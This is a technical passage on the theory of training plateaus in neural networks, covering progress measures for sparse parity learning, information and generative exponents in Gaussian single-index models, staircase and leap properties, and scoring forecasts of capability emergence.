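At v = 5, one fifth of the training time is left. For larger k, integrating dv/dt = v^(k−1) gives a remaining time of 1/((k−2)v^(k−2)). No such formula is known for an ordinary ReLU network, where neurons start with different gaps and affect one another through the output.

This measure also requires the most prior knowledge, since nobody can select the relevant weights without knowing the support. Barak's essay describes a corresponding difficulty outside toy problems, where we may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable components, especially before we have solved it.

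### The Fourier gap along the training path

The relevant weights show how far they have separated from the irrelevant ones, and the Fourier gap shows how fast they are separating. The gap is calculated from the correlations of the neuron's activation with larger and smaller parities. It grew in the ten sine-neuron runs for which Barak and colleagues computed it during training.

The gap's growth matters for the random-walk picture of learning, which treats the drift as constant. If the gap shrank as the weights moved, a signal present at the start might never accumulate enough for learning to succeed. A growing gap means that later steps contribute more than earlier ones, but ten runs of one kind of neuron are weak evidence that the gap grows in general.

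In the disjoint-PolyNet, the gap can grow many times larger before the error falls much. With k = 3, the gap is v², the product of the other two relevant weights. It quadruples in the first half of training. After 80% of the training time, it is 25 times its starting value, while the error is still 47%.

The gap helps explain why the weights separate, but it is impractical to monitor. Calculating it exactly requires averaging the gradient over all 2ⁿ inputs, which is 32,768 when n = 15 and about 10¹⁵ when n = 50. Sampling doesn't help, because anyone with enough examples to resolve the gap could identify the support and stop training.

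### The largest weight movement

The third measure needs only the current weights and the starting ones:

M_t = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

The largest change in any single weight can show progress that the loss conceals. Barak and colleagues plotted it for networks learning a parity and for a control whose labels were noise, so that there was nothing to learn. On the parity, it grew while the loss was still flat, before the loss eventually fell, and this growth was distinguishable from that of the control.

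To see why this works without knowledge of the support, treat each irrelevant weight as a random walk whose steps have mean zero and standard deviation σ. After t steps its displacement is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ√t. A standard tail bound then gives

P(|displacement| > u) ≤ 2·exp(−u²/(2σ²t))

There are n such weights. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them exceeds u is at most n times as large, or 2n·exp(−u²/(2σ²t)). This equals 1 when

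u = σ√(2t ln 2n)

and drops off quickly for larger u, so the largest of n random walks is typically no bigger than about this. A relevant weight has an average step of β in a consistent direction and moves about βt. Setting βt equal to the noise level gives the time at which drift wins:

t* = 2σ² ln(2n)/β²

For n = 50, σ = 1 and β = 0.05, this is 2 × 4.605/0.0025, or about 3,700 steps.

| Steps | Drift of a relevant weight | Noise level for the largest of 50 walks |
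|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 96 |
| 3,700 | 185 | 185 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 303 |

The estimate is somewhat pessimistic. The median of the largest walk is closer to 2.5 standard deviations than the 3.03 in the formula, so drift usually exceeds it after about 2,400 steps. The relevant weights are also noisy. At 3,700 steps, a relevant weight's displacement has a mean of 185 and a standard deviation of 61, so one may be well ahead while another is still indistinguishable from the noise. The measure can give early warning partly because it responds to the weight that is ahead, while the loss doesn't fall until all k relevant weights have emerged.

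The formula also matches the amount of data that the Fourier gap requires. The drift is proportional to the gap, which shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2) for the majority-function neuron, so t* grows like n^(k−1)·ln n. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise and divides t* by four, so the total number of examples stays the same. For the parity of 4 bits out of 31 with batches of 32, where the noise was fifty times the signal, t* is about 20,600 steps.

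Taking the maximum is important in a network with many weights. A layer of 100 neurons on 50 inputs has 5,000 weights, but with β and σ as before, t* only doubles, to about 7,400 steps, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of weights. If we summed the squared movements instead, and only three of the 5,000 weights were drifting, those three would account for half the total only after about 670,000 steps.

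In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) describe the measures in the 2022 paper as task-specific. That description fits the relevant weights and the Fourier gap, but it fits the largest movement less well, because that measure uses neither the support nor the labels. Their alternatives use the labels but no other structure of the task. One of them, the critical dimension, is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the network's last hidden layer leaves the classes linearly separable at least half the time. A smaller value means a more robust separation.

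However, the largest movement is hard to interpret without knowing the noise level. A displacement of 185 means little if noise alone would produce about that much, and σ depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the network. A control run with random labels can show the noise level. Another check is how the movement grows over time, since quadrupling the number of steps doubles the size of a random walk but quadruples a steady drift. Both checks assume that large movements come from learning the rule, and this assumption fails on a parity-matching task where the data are reused. Spectral detectors, which examine whole weight matrices, are another attempt to detect progress without knowing the support.

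### Networks with no plateau

Sometimes the ordinary training curve is enough to show progress. When Barak and colleagues trained wide networks with polynomial activations, the error fell from the start.

Before any training, a neuron with activation z³, where z = w·x, and random signs as weights on 50 bits has a correlation of about 0.0045, positive or negative, with a three-bit parity. Expanding (w·x)³ gives a product for every triple of bits, each with a coefficient of +6 or −6, and one of these products is the parity. A ReLU neuron without a bias has zero correlation with the parity because its output is (z + |z|)/2, where z contains only single bits and |z| contains only products of an even number of bits.

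A wide network can add up many correlations as small as 0.0045. Suppose the output weights start at zero and take one step along the exact average gradient. Each neuron then has an output weight whose sign matches its correlation. With 1,000 neurons, this step reduces the classification error to about 44% without changing any hidden weights. With 100 neurons, it reduces the error only to about 48%.

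This calculation assumes idealised starting weights, and it doesn't establish how much the hidden weights moved in the actual runs. But it shows that a plateau depends on the network as well as the target. For the same parity, early progress may be visible in the loss with one architecture but only in a special measure with another.

### From a plot to a forecast

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists hidden progress in online sparse-parity learning as proved. It has been proved for the disjoint-PolyNet, but the evidence for gradual progress in ordinary networks is still experimental.

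Those experiments did not test the measures as warnings. Barak and colleagues did not report lead times (the number of steps between an alarm and the event it warns of) or use any of the measures to forecast when training would succeed. They also did not set an alarm threshold or count how often it would be crossed in negative runs, where the ability never appears. The random-label control is a negative run, and it is useful evidence that the largest movement depends on more than how long training has run, but it does not give a false-alarm rate.

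To predict which runs will finish sooner, a measure has to be further along in those runs at a given step, say step 5,000. If it rose along the same curve in every run, it would carry no more information than the step count. The random-walk model gives some reason to expect such a difference between runs, because doubling the drift divides t* by four. Checking this would require recording the measure at a fixed step in many runs and comparing it with their finishing times.

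In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) credits the 2022 paper with establishing hidden progress and adds requirements for a scored forecast. The forecaster sees only the record up to the present and may raise one alarm, which gets no credit if it comes after the event. Howe also insists on reporting lead time together with how well the alarms rank the runs, because a rule can rank them perfectly by detecting each success as it happens.

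Accepting more false alarms gives a longer lead time. In the random-walk example, if the alarm level is 3.03 standard deviations, the average relevant weight crosses it after 3,700 steps, but a single check of a network with 50 purely random weights would give a false alarm about 11% of the time. Raising the level to 4 standard deviations reduces this to 0.3% but delays the crossing to 6,400 steps. A monitor that checks repeatedly throughout training needs a higher level still, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

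Howe's claim that earlier work never scored its indicators in this way is slightly too strong. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), from two months earlier, reports lead times together with false-positive rates on held-out runs, 5 that grokked and 12 that did not. It found the same tradeoff, with lower thresholds giving earlier alarms but more false ones. By contrast, the comparison of progress measures in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses four runs that all grokked, so it cannot provide a false-positive rate.

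Even if a detector raised no alarms on the twelve negative runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 negative runs with no alarms. For small parities these runs take little compute, since a run with random labels needs no more than any other.

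## What sets the length of the plateau when one direction matters?

Forecasting when a run will succeed requires a formula that relates a measure of progress to the time left. Among the parity learners, only the disjoint-PolyNet has one. A similar formula holds for an ordinary neuron when the target depends on a single direction and the inputs are Gaussian. It uses the overlap m between the neuron's weight vector w and the hidden direction u.

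### The information exponent

Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities. For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite polynomials take the place of the parities. The first three are

h₁(z) = z,  h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2,  h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6

For a standard Gaussian z, the square of each normalized Hermite polynomial hⱼ(z) averages 1, and the product of any two different ones averages 0. The degree-j Hermite coefficient of a link function g is cⱼ = E[g(z)hⱼ(z)], the correlation of g with hⱼ.

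These polynomials turn overlaps into powers. If w and u both have length 1, then

E[hⱼ(u·x)·hⱼ(w·x)] = mʲ

and the average is zero when the two degrees differ. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, use this to write down the exact squared loss of a neuron that has the right link function and lacks only the direction:

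L(m) = 2·Σⱼ cⱼ²(1 − mʲ) + noise variance

A random starting direction has an overlap m of about 1/√d with u. With d = 10,000, m is about 0.01, m² is about 0.0001 and m³ is about 0.000001. So at the start, the lowest nonconstant power of m with a nonzero coefficient outweighs the higher powers. Its degree is the information exponent s.

- s = 1: g(z) = z, and also the ReLU and z³, since z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z.
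- s = 2: g(z) = z² and |z|.
- s = 3: g(z) = z³ − 3z.

Subtracting 3z from z³ thus raises the exponent from 1 to 3, although the two curves look similar for large z.

Ben Arous and colleagues analysed online gradient descent with one fresh example per step, rescaling the weights to length 1 after each step. They proved that the neuron needs about d examples to find u when s = 1, about d log d when s = 2, and about d^(s−1) when s is 3 or more, up to further logarithmic factors. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that means 10,000 examples for s = 1, 92,000 for s = 2 and 100 million for s = 3. The upper bounds assume a start with positive overlap, which has probability ½. The matching lower bound for s ≥ 3 also assumes a small learning rate. If the rate only has to stay bounded as d grows, their argument gives a weaker lower bound of d^(s/2).

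Nearly all of this data is needed to reach a noticeable overlap. Once the overlap reaches a fixed size such as 0.1, the neuron needs only about d more examples, whatever s is. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions and random starting weights, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. When the weights started at an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million examples were more than enough for both.

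The match between the neuron's link function and the target's also matters. If the target is z² − 1 and the neuron is linear, the average loss is the same for every direction, so the weights wander indefinitely. With a smaller mismatch between link functions at degree 4, the overlap rises to about 0.71 and stays there.

### A clock for the plateau

The average gradient changes the overlap at a rate proportional to m^(s−1)(1 − m²). The last factor matters only near the end. Dropping it and the constant leaves

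dm/dt = m^(s−1)

For s = 3 this is the equation of the three-block PolyNet. Its solution is 1/m(t) = 1/m(0) − t, so with d = 10,000 and a start at 0.01,

1/m(t) = 100 − t

| Time | Overlap m | 1/m | Fall in the loss (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.0008% |
| 90 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 95 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 98 | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5% |

The overlap reaches 0.2 after 95 of about 100 time units, when the loss has fallen by less than 1%. (With the factor 1 − m² restored, the overlap reaches 0.9 just after time 100.)

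The overlap column has much the same shape as the loss column. Only 1/m changes at a constant rate. A plot of m against time would show a flat line and then a jump, even though m is the quantity that training has to increase.

At time 50, anyone who knows u can compute the overlap of 0.02 directly from the weights. The loss also reflects this overlap in principle, as the PolyNet's error did, but detecting it from the loss would take at least 16 billion test examples.

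Which scale gives a straight line depends on the information exponent:

| s | Equation | Quantity that changes steadily | Total time, d = 10,000 | Share of the time before the loss falls by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dm/dt = 1 | m | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | dm/dt = m | log m | 4.6 | 50% |
| 3 | dm/dt = m² | 1/m | 100 | 95% |
| 4 | dm/dt = m³ | 1/m² | 5,000 | 99.9% |

The wrong scale can overstate or understate progress. Suppose s = 2 and the observer plots 1/m. Halfway through the run, 1/m has dropped from 100 to 10, so the run looks nine-tenths finished, but the loss has fallen by only 1%. Edelman's condition that a progress measure should improve continuously is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a measure can pass or fail a visual check depending on the axis. The right axis depends on an exponent that nobody knows for a real task.

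### Gradient noise and the forecast

The equation uses the average gradient, but online training uses one example at a time. Ben Arous and colleagues write the learning rate as δ/d. Each step then advances time in the equation by about δ/d and adds a random error of about the same size to the overlap. After T steps, the elapsed time is Tδ/d and the accumulated error is about δ√T/d.

For s ≥ 3, this is enough to recover the number of examples. The clock has to reach about d^((s−2)/2), and the accumulated error should stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d. The condition on the error limits δ to √(d/T). With that value the clock shows √(T/d), which reaches d^((s−2)/2) when

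T = d^(s−1)

The same argument applies as for parities. The initial signal is m^(s−1), or d^(−(s−1)/2), which shrinks as the dimension grows, at the same rate as the Fourier gap of an s-bit parity.

With s = 3 and d = 10,000, δ is 0.01 and the run takes 100 million steps. The first step moves the overlap by 10⁻¹⁰ on average, with a random error ten thousand times as large. Over the whole run, the errors add up to about 0.01, as large as the neuron's initial overlap.

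How far ahead an observer could forecast the end of the plateau depends heavily on the starting overlap, m. Among random starts with positive overlap, the best tenth have m above 0.016 and the worst tenth have m below 0.0013. Without noise, the best tenth would finish within 61 time units, while the worst tenth would need about 800. The noiseless estimate is useless for the worst tenth, because noise soon moves the overlap by several times its starting value.

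For a run that starts at 0.01 and happens to stay close to its expected path, the uncertainty shrinks as the overlap grows. At time 50, the noise still to come is about 0.007 on an overlap of 0.02, so the forecast of 50 more units could be off by a third. At time 90, it is about 0.003 on an overlap of 0.1, so the forecast of 10 more units could be off by 3%. The later forecast would still be a useful warning, since 10 million steps remain and the loss has fallen by only 0.1%. These rough figures set the size of the noise on a single example to 1. A smaller learning rate makes the timing more regular, but reducing the accumulated noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples.

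The simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues show the same pattern. Runs from random starts escaped the plateau at widely different times, partly because their starting overlaps differed. Runs that began with an overlap of 0.5 stayed close to the curve that the average gradient predicts.

### Changing the labels

The information exponent describes learners that follow the gradient of the squared loss. In that gradient, the label y appears only as a factor multiplying a function of the input, so only the correlations of y itself with the Hermite polynomials matter. A learner may also transform the labels first.

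Take y = z³ − 3z. Its correlations with h₁ and h₂ are zero. Squaring the label gives z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z², and the average of this times z² − 1 is 36, so y² has information exponent 2. Cubing works even better. The average of z·y³ is

E[z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324

so y³ has information exponent 1, and the plain average of y³·x points along u.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the generative exponent of a polynomial is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise, and an algorithm that transforms the labels can learn any polynomial link function from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

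For some link functions, no transformation of the labels lowers the information exponent. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists z²·exp(−z²) as an example with information exponent 4. This function is even, so the labels carry no first- or third-order signal. It also rises to a peak at |z| = 1 and then falls, so nearly every label could have come from two values of |z|, one on each side of 1. These values contribute to the average of z² − 1 with opposite signs, and for this function the contributions cancel exactly at every label. No transformation of y can therefore recover a second-order signal, so the generative exponent is also 4.

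For a generative exponent of k*, Damian and colleagues give the number of examples needed as about d^(k*/2) or d, whichever is larger. A specially designed algorithm achieves this, and no statistical query or low-degree polynomial method can do better. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* finds that even when this exponent is small, if the labels are very noisy and the link function is symmetric, an efficient algorithm can need far more data than is information-theoretically necessary.

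A learner can also learn from fewer examples without changing the labels. One method smooths the loss, roughly by averaging it over weight vectors near the current one. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) reports that this takes d^(s/2) examples instead of d^(s−1), which for s = 3 and d = 10,000 is one million instead of 100 million. The d^(s/2) rate is the best possible for learners that use the labels only as a multiplying factor.

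### Reusing an example, and how large the step must be

Ordinary training doesn't cube the labels, but taking two gradient steps on the same example has a similar effect. Let σ be the neuron's activation and use the correlation loss. The first step, with learning rate η, adds η·y·σ′(w·x)·x to the weights. On the same example, the input to the activation then changes from w·x to about

w·x + ηd·y·σ′(w·x)

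because x·x is close to d. The second gradient is y times σ′ at this new point. Expanding it gives the usual term y·σ′(w·x) plus

ηd·y²·σ″(w·x)·σ′(w·x)

and further terms in y³ and higher powers. The second step therefore contains transformed labels, although nobody transformed them.

The best known guarantees for full-batch gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, still depended on the information exponent, even though training on the whole data set at every step should benefit most if reuse were all that mattered. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) attributes these weak guarantees to the proofs, which require the measured gradient to be accurate at all possible weights at once. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, point to the learning rate instead. The y² term is proportional to ηd, so it disappears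 when the steps are tiny.

They worked this out for a general family of online algorithms, including a new one that they call alternating SGD. For each example, it first updates the neuron's output weight with learning rate η. It then uses the new output weight to update the hidden weights on the same example, and afterwards resets the output weight. The hidden update contains

y·σ′(w·x) + η·y²·σ(w·x)·σ′(w·x)

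For the target z³ − 3z, whose square has exponent 2, the number of examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

d² and d/η²

The two are equal at η = 1/√d. With d = 10,000, any η below 0.01 needs about 100 million examples. The number drops to about a million at η = 0.1 and about 10,000 at η = 1. Taking two steps on each example gives the same pattern with ηd in place of η, so the number starts to drop at η = d^(−3/2), which is one millionth for the same d. When η is about 1/d, two-step training can learn any polynomial link function from about d examples. These results assume that certain Hermite coefficients of the activation have the right sign. A randomly chosen activation satisfies this with a probability that doesn't shrink as d grows.

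A larger η also changes the clock. Ignoring constants, the overlap now follows

dm/dt = ηm + m²

At the start m is 0.01, so with η = 0.1 the first term is ten times the second. The overlap grows exponentially until it nears 0.1, so log m rises steadily. The run takes 23 time units instead of about 100. Each step can also be ten times as large, because the stronger signal allows for more noise, so the number of steps falls from 100 million to about 2.3 million. The target, network and data are the same in both cases, but a forecast based on 1/m and calibrated at a low learning rate would be wrong at the higher one.

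To test the theory, Tsiolis and colleagues trained one neuron on z³ − 3z at 50 learning rates, fixing the starting overlap at 1/√d. For both algorithms, the number of examples needed to reach an overlap of 0.5 was constant at low learning rates and fell as a power law above a critical rate. Plain online training showed no such break. The critical rate was lower in higher dimensions, as predicted, but the simulations covered only d = 25, 50 and 75. Over that range 1/√d falls only from 0.20 to 0.12, so the results are stronger evidence that the transition exists than they are for its exponent.

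### Ordinary gradient descent

Most of this theory assumes that the weights are rescaled to length 1 after each step, which ordinary training does not do. The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues also requires a very small learning rate, about d^(−3/2) for s = 3, and statistical query bounds let an adversary choose the noise. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) removed these assumptions. They proved that, for any learning rate up to about 1/√d, standard gradient descent on single examples makes no real progress on the loss for about d^(s−1) steps, or about d steps when s = 1.

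Their argument starts from the fact that the gradient for one neuron is always a number times the input. After T steps the weights are

w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T)

If the numbers aₜ were constant, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction. Its distance from the start would grow like √(Td) and its component along u like √T, so the overlap would stay near 1/√d however far the weights moved. In real training, each aₜ depends on the current example and all earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir show that the conclusion still holds if the average gradient is weak and rare, very large gradients don't dominate. The starting signal, of size d^(−(s−1)/2), then takes about d^(s−1) steps to emerge from the noise.

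For two-layer networks with activations such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, the bound holds even when the width is a large power of d. For deeper networks, it requires d to be much larger than the width and assumes that the gradients stay well behaved. The target must be bounded, which excludes z³ − 3z but allows z²·exp(−z²). The proof uses the correlation loss and doesn't cover reused batches or transformed labels.

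The exponent predicts the length of the plateau only if the first nonzero Hermite coefficient is not too small, as an example in the same paper shows. The target sin(u·x), with u of length √d, has information exponent 1, which would normally make it easy to learn, but its first Hermite coefficient is √d·exp(−d/2), about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for d = 100. Barzilai and Shamir prove that two-layer networks stay stuck on this target for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps.

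The random walk also makes it harder to use the largest weight movement, the parity measure that can be computed without knowing the support. On bits, the whole drift falls on k weights. If u is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each weight receives a hundredth of the drift but the usual noise. With a constant drift, the largest movement would then take 10,000 times as long to stand out as the movement along u. A measure for Gaussian single-index models therefore has to find a direction rather than a coordinate.

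### When the length of the weights can change

If the length of the weights can change, training has an extra stage before the plateau. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of neurons with the activation z², trained online on targets of the same form. The length of the weights changes first, while the overlaps remain negligible. With one neuron and one hidden direction, the formula for the loss gives 4 at the start and 2.67 once the length has settled, so the loss falls by a third before the neuron has learned anything about the direction. A detector that responded to any large change in the weights would raise a false alarm during this stage.

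During the plateau that follows, the overlaps grow exponentially, as expected for s = 2, while the loss barely changes. Each neuron grows independently of the others until the overlaps are large, and the neuron that happened to start with the best alignment largely determines when the network leaves the plateau. In simulations with 10,000 input dimensions, the measured overlaps closely followed the predicted curves.

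Extra neurons help very little. For a single hidden direction and a learning rate scaled to the width, Bocchi and colleagues find that the average relative fall in the loss after time t on the plateau is

4ε²(exp(16t) − 1)/(3 − p/(p + 2))

where p is the number of neurons and ε is the typical starting overlap. The width affects only the denominator, which is 2.67 for one neuron and approaches 2 for very many. With ε = 0.01, the time until the loss has fallen by 10% shrinks from 0.41 to 0.39, about 4%. This matches the limited benefit of width in the parity experiments.

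### One hidden direction in each layer

A deeper target can have a plateau even when each of its layers would be easy to learn separately. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Dai and Bruna, 2026) analyses a two-layer target whose input is a set of d patches with d numbers each. The target projects every patch onto the same hidden direction and applies a link function, then projects the d results onto a second hidden direction and applies a link function again. The network has the same two-layer form, and both layers are trained together, with rescaled weights and fresh examples.

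Let ρ be the overlap in the first layer and χ the overlap in the second. When the link function has information exponent 1, their early growth follows, apart from small corrections,

dρ/dt = aχ,  dχ/dt = aρ

for some constant a. Each layer learns at a rate set by how much the other has learned, and at the start neither has learned much. Adding the equations shows that ρ + χ grows exponentially, while subtracting them shows that any difference between the two shrinks. With a = 1 and both overlaps starting at 0.01, the growth takes 4.6 time units, compared with 1 for a single layer. So two layers with exponent 1 share the clock of one layer with exponent 2.

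Dai and Bruna prove that about d·log²d examples are enough for both overlaps to reach a fixed size if no single coordinate dominates either hidden direction. Their proof doesn't extend to link functions with a higher exponent, where each overlap's growth also depends on a power of itself. For these functions, the initial drift is smaller than the corrections the equations leave out. Online training failed to learn these targets in their simulations.

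## What happens when the target depends on several directions?

In Dai and Bruna's two-layer target, each layer learns faster once the other has made progress. Relevant bits and directions can help one another in the same way if the target contains some simpler terms. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets on d random bits:

x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

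Both targets depend on the same three bits, and methods with fixed features need about d³ examples for either. A neural network can learn the second target from about d examples but needs more for the first.

### Staircases and leaps

The early gradients explain the difference. Every term that contains bit i contributes to the gradient on a neuron's weight wᵢ. For a smooth activation and small weights, the contribution is roughly proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other bits in the term. Ignoring constants and smaller contributions, the weights for the second target grow as

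dw₁/dt = 1,  dw₂/dt = w₁,  dw₃/dt = w₁w₂

If the weights start near zero, then w₁ = t, w₂ = t²/2 and w₃ = t⁴/8. All three reach 0.5 within 1.5 time units, however large d is. The single-bit term makes w₁ grow, w₁ then makes w₂ grow, and together they make w₃ grow. If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the gradient on each weight is the product of the other two, which both start at about 1/√d.

A target has the merged-staircase property if we can order its terms so that each adds at most one new bit. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has it, because the first four terms introduce the bits one at a time. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃x₄ adds two bits at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that wide two-layer networks can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if it has this property. They also proved the converse for almost all choices of the coefficients, when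 the two layers are trained in separate phases. The exceptions they found come from symmetries in the target.

*SGD learning on neural networks*, by the same researchers, extends the idea to terms that add several bits. Each ordering of the terms has a largest number of new bits added by a single term, and the leap is the smallest such number over all orderings. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, taking x₁ first leaves three new bits for the second term, while the opposite order adds four at once. The leap is therefore 3, the same as for x₁x₂x₃.

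They conjecture that online training takes about d^(L−1) steps for a leap of L, or about d steps when L = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors and except for a negligible set of coefficients. An extra term can therefore make a target much easier to learn. The product of ten bits alone should take about d⁹ steps, but adding the product of the first five to the target should reduce this to about d⁴. The proof covers certain sums of products of Gaussian inputs and assumes that the layers are trained separately and the size of the weights is capped.

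With Gaussian inputs, the degree of each new factor counts towards the leap, so the leap of a single-index model is its information exponent. The axes also matter. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ appears to have leap 1. But with u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, it becomes

√2·u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2

Here u₂ appears only as a square, so the leap is 2. A network whose starting weights favour no axes faces the larger value.

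### Three loss curves

If every term has coefficient 1, each one contributes 1 to the initial squared loss. The theory then predicts these curves, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Target | Leap | Squared loss | Hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | Falls from 3 to 0 in about d steps, with no long plateau | Brief, as each weight sets the next one moving |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | Stays at 1 for about d² steps, then falls to 0 | The weights on bits 1, 2 and 3 grow together |
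| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | Falls from 2 to 1 in about d steps, stays there for about d² steps, then falls to 0 | The weights on bits 2, 3 and 4 grow together |

On the third target, the loss falls by half early in training. After that, w₁ is large, so the gradient on each remaining weight is roughly the product of the other two, as in a three-bit parity. If these three weights start equal, they have only doubled by the midpoint of the second plateau. Early success on x₁ is almost no help in predicting when the loss will fall again.

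Experiments in *SGD learning on neural networks* show this behaviour. A five-layer network trained on 50-bit inputs learned x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₁x₂⋯x₈ in stages separated by plateaus, and its first-layer weights aligned with the relevant bits in groups. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂⋯x₆, the plateaus became more pronounced as the input grew from 50 to 400 bits. By contrast, a two-layer network trained on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50-bit inputs aligned its weights with all three relevant bits in under 5,000 steps, without a plateau.

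The learning rate also affects how long each plateau lasts. Suppose a target has a leap of 2 followed by a leap of 4. If the learning rate is small enough for the leap of 4, the proof gives about d² steps for the leap of 2, compared with about d steps at a rate chosen for the leap of 2. In the experiments, networks with a constant learning rate still seemed to learn in the shorter times, which the proof doesn't explain.

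For a single product of D Gaussian inputs, the same paper proves that no weight moves by more than about 1/√(d log d) during an initial period that is shorter than the full training time only by a power of log d. The weights start at size 1/√d, so the relative change is at most about 1/√(log d), which tends to zero very slowly. At d = 10,000 it is still 0.33, ignoring the unknown constant in the bound, so the theorem doesn't rule out measurable movement.

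Refitting the output layer would reveal much less. If a narrow network stops training during this period, even the best output weights explain at most a fraction log(d)/d^D of the target's variance. For D = 3 and d = 100, that is about five millionths. Someone who tested the hidden layer this way would conclude that it had learned nothing.

### Overlap between subspaces

With one hidden direction, the overlap is a single cosine. With r directions, we compare the true subspace with the learned one. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the true subspace, and let the columns of V do the same for the learned subspace. The singular values of VᵀU are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. If all r cosines are 1, the learned subspace contains every true direction.

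Researchers often reduce these cosines to one number. Montanari and Wang use the smallest singular value as their test of whether a network has begun to learn all the directions in a group. Damian and colleagues use the distance between the projections onto the two subspaces, which equals √(1 − c²), where c is the smallest cosine, if both subspaces have the same dimension. A third option is the average squared cosine. With two hidden directions, they give the following values:

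| State of training | Cosines | Average square | Smallest cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| First direction found | 1, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Second direction emerging | 1, 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Both partly learned | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

When a network finds directions in sequence, the smallest cosine does not reflect the discovery of the first direction. The average cosine rises at that point, but then barely changes while the overlap with the second direction grows tenfold. The average can also be the same whether the network has found one direction or partly learned two, although the time remaining could be very different. Each cosine should therefore be plotted separately.

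The choice of V also matters. One hundred random neurons in 1,000 dimensions span a subspace whose squared overlap with any given direction averages 0.1. With 1,000 neurons, the span is almost certainly the whole space, so every cosine is 1 before training starts. A useful measure has to keep only the few directions in which the weights are largest, and the researcher has to choose how many to keep.

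A network can have large weights on every relevant bit and still fail to learn the target. One example is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, one of the symmetric exceptions that Abbe and colleagues describe. Swapping bits 1 and 2 while also swapping bits 3 and 4 leaves this target unchanged. In the wide-network limit, every neuron therefore keeps equal weights on bits 1 and 2, and equal weights on bits 3 and 4. All four weights may be large, which would look like success on a parity, but the neurons cover only two of the four dimensions. They cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₂x₃, so the loss stays above zero.

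Even finding the whole subspace doesn't guarantee a low loss. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, a two-layer network trained on the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs quickly aligned with the three relevant coordinates but struggled to fit the terms. A deeper network found a better fit faster. Overlap can only measure progress in finding the relevant inputs, not in learning how the target depends on them.

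### How much data the hidden directions require

The leap applies to learners that use the labels only as a multiplying factor. As with a single direction, transforming the labels can reduce the amount of data needed. Damian and colleagues define the generative leap by treating every direction found so far as part of the label:

1. Start with no known directions.
2. Find the lowest degree k at which some function of the label and the known directions correlates with a Hermite polynomial of the unknown ones.
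3. Add all the directions that this correlation reveals, and repeat until none are left.

The generative leap k* is the largest degree needed at any stage. It is never larger than the corresponding leap for untransformed labels.

For Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of hidden directions, the sample requirement has the same form as for a single direction. An algorithm can recover the whole subspace from about d^(k*/2) samples, or d if that is larger, without knowing the link function. Low-degree polynomial methods cannot do better.

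The Gaussian version of the third target shows how much a transformation can help:

y = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Its ordinary leap is 3, so online training should take about d² samples. Squaring the label makes all four directions detectable from a second-order average, because the average of y²(zᵢ² − 1) is 4 for z₁ and 2 for each of the other three. The generative leap is 2, so about d samples are enough.

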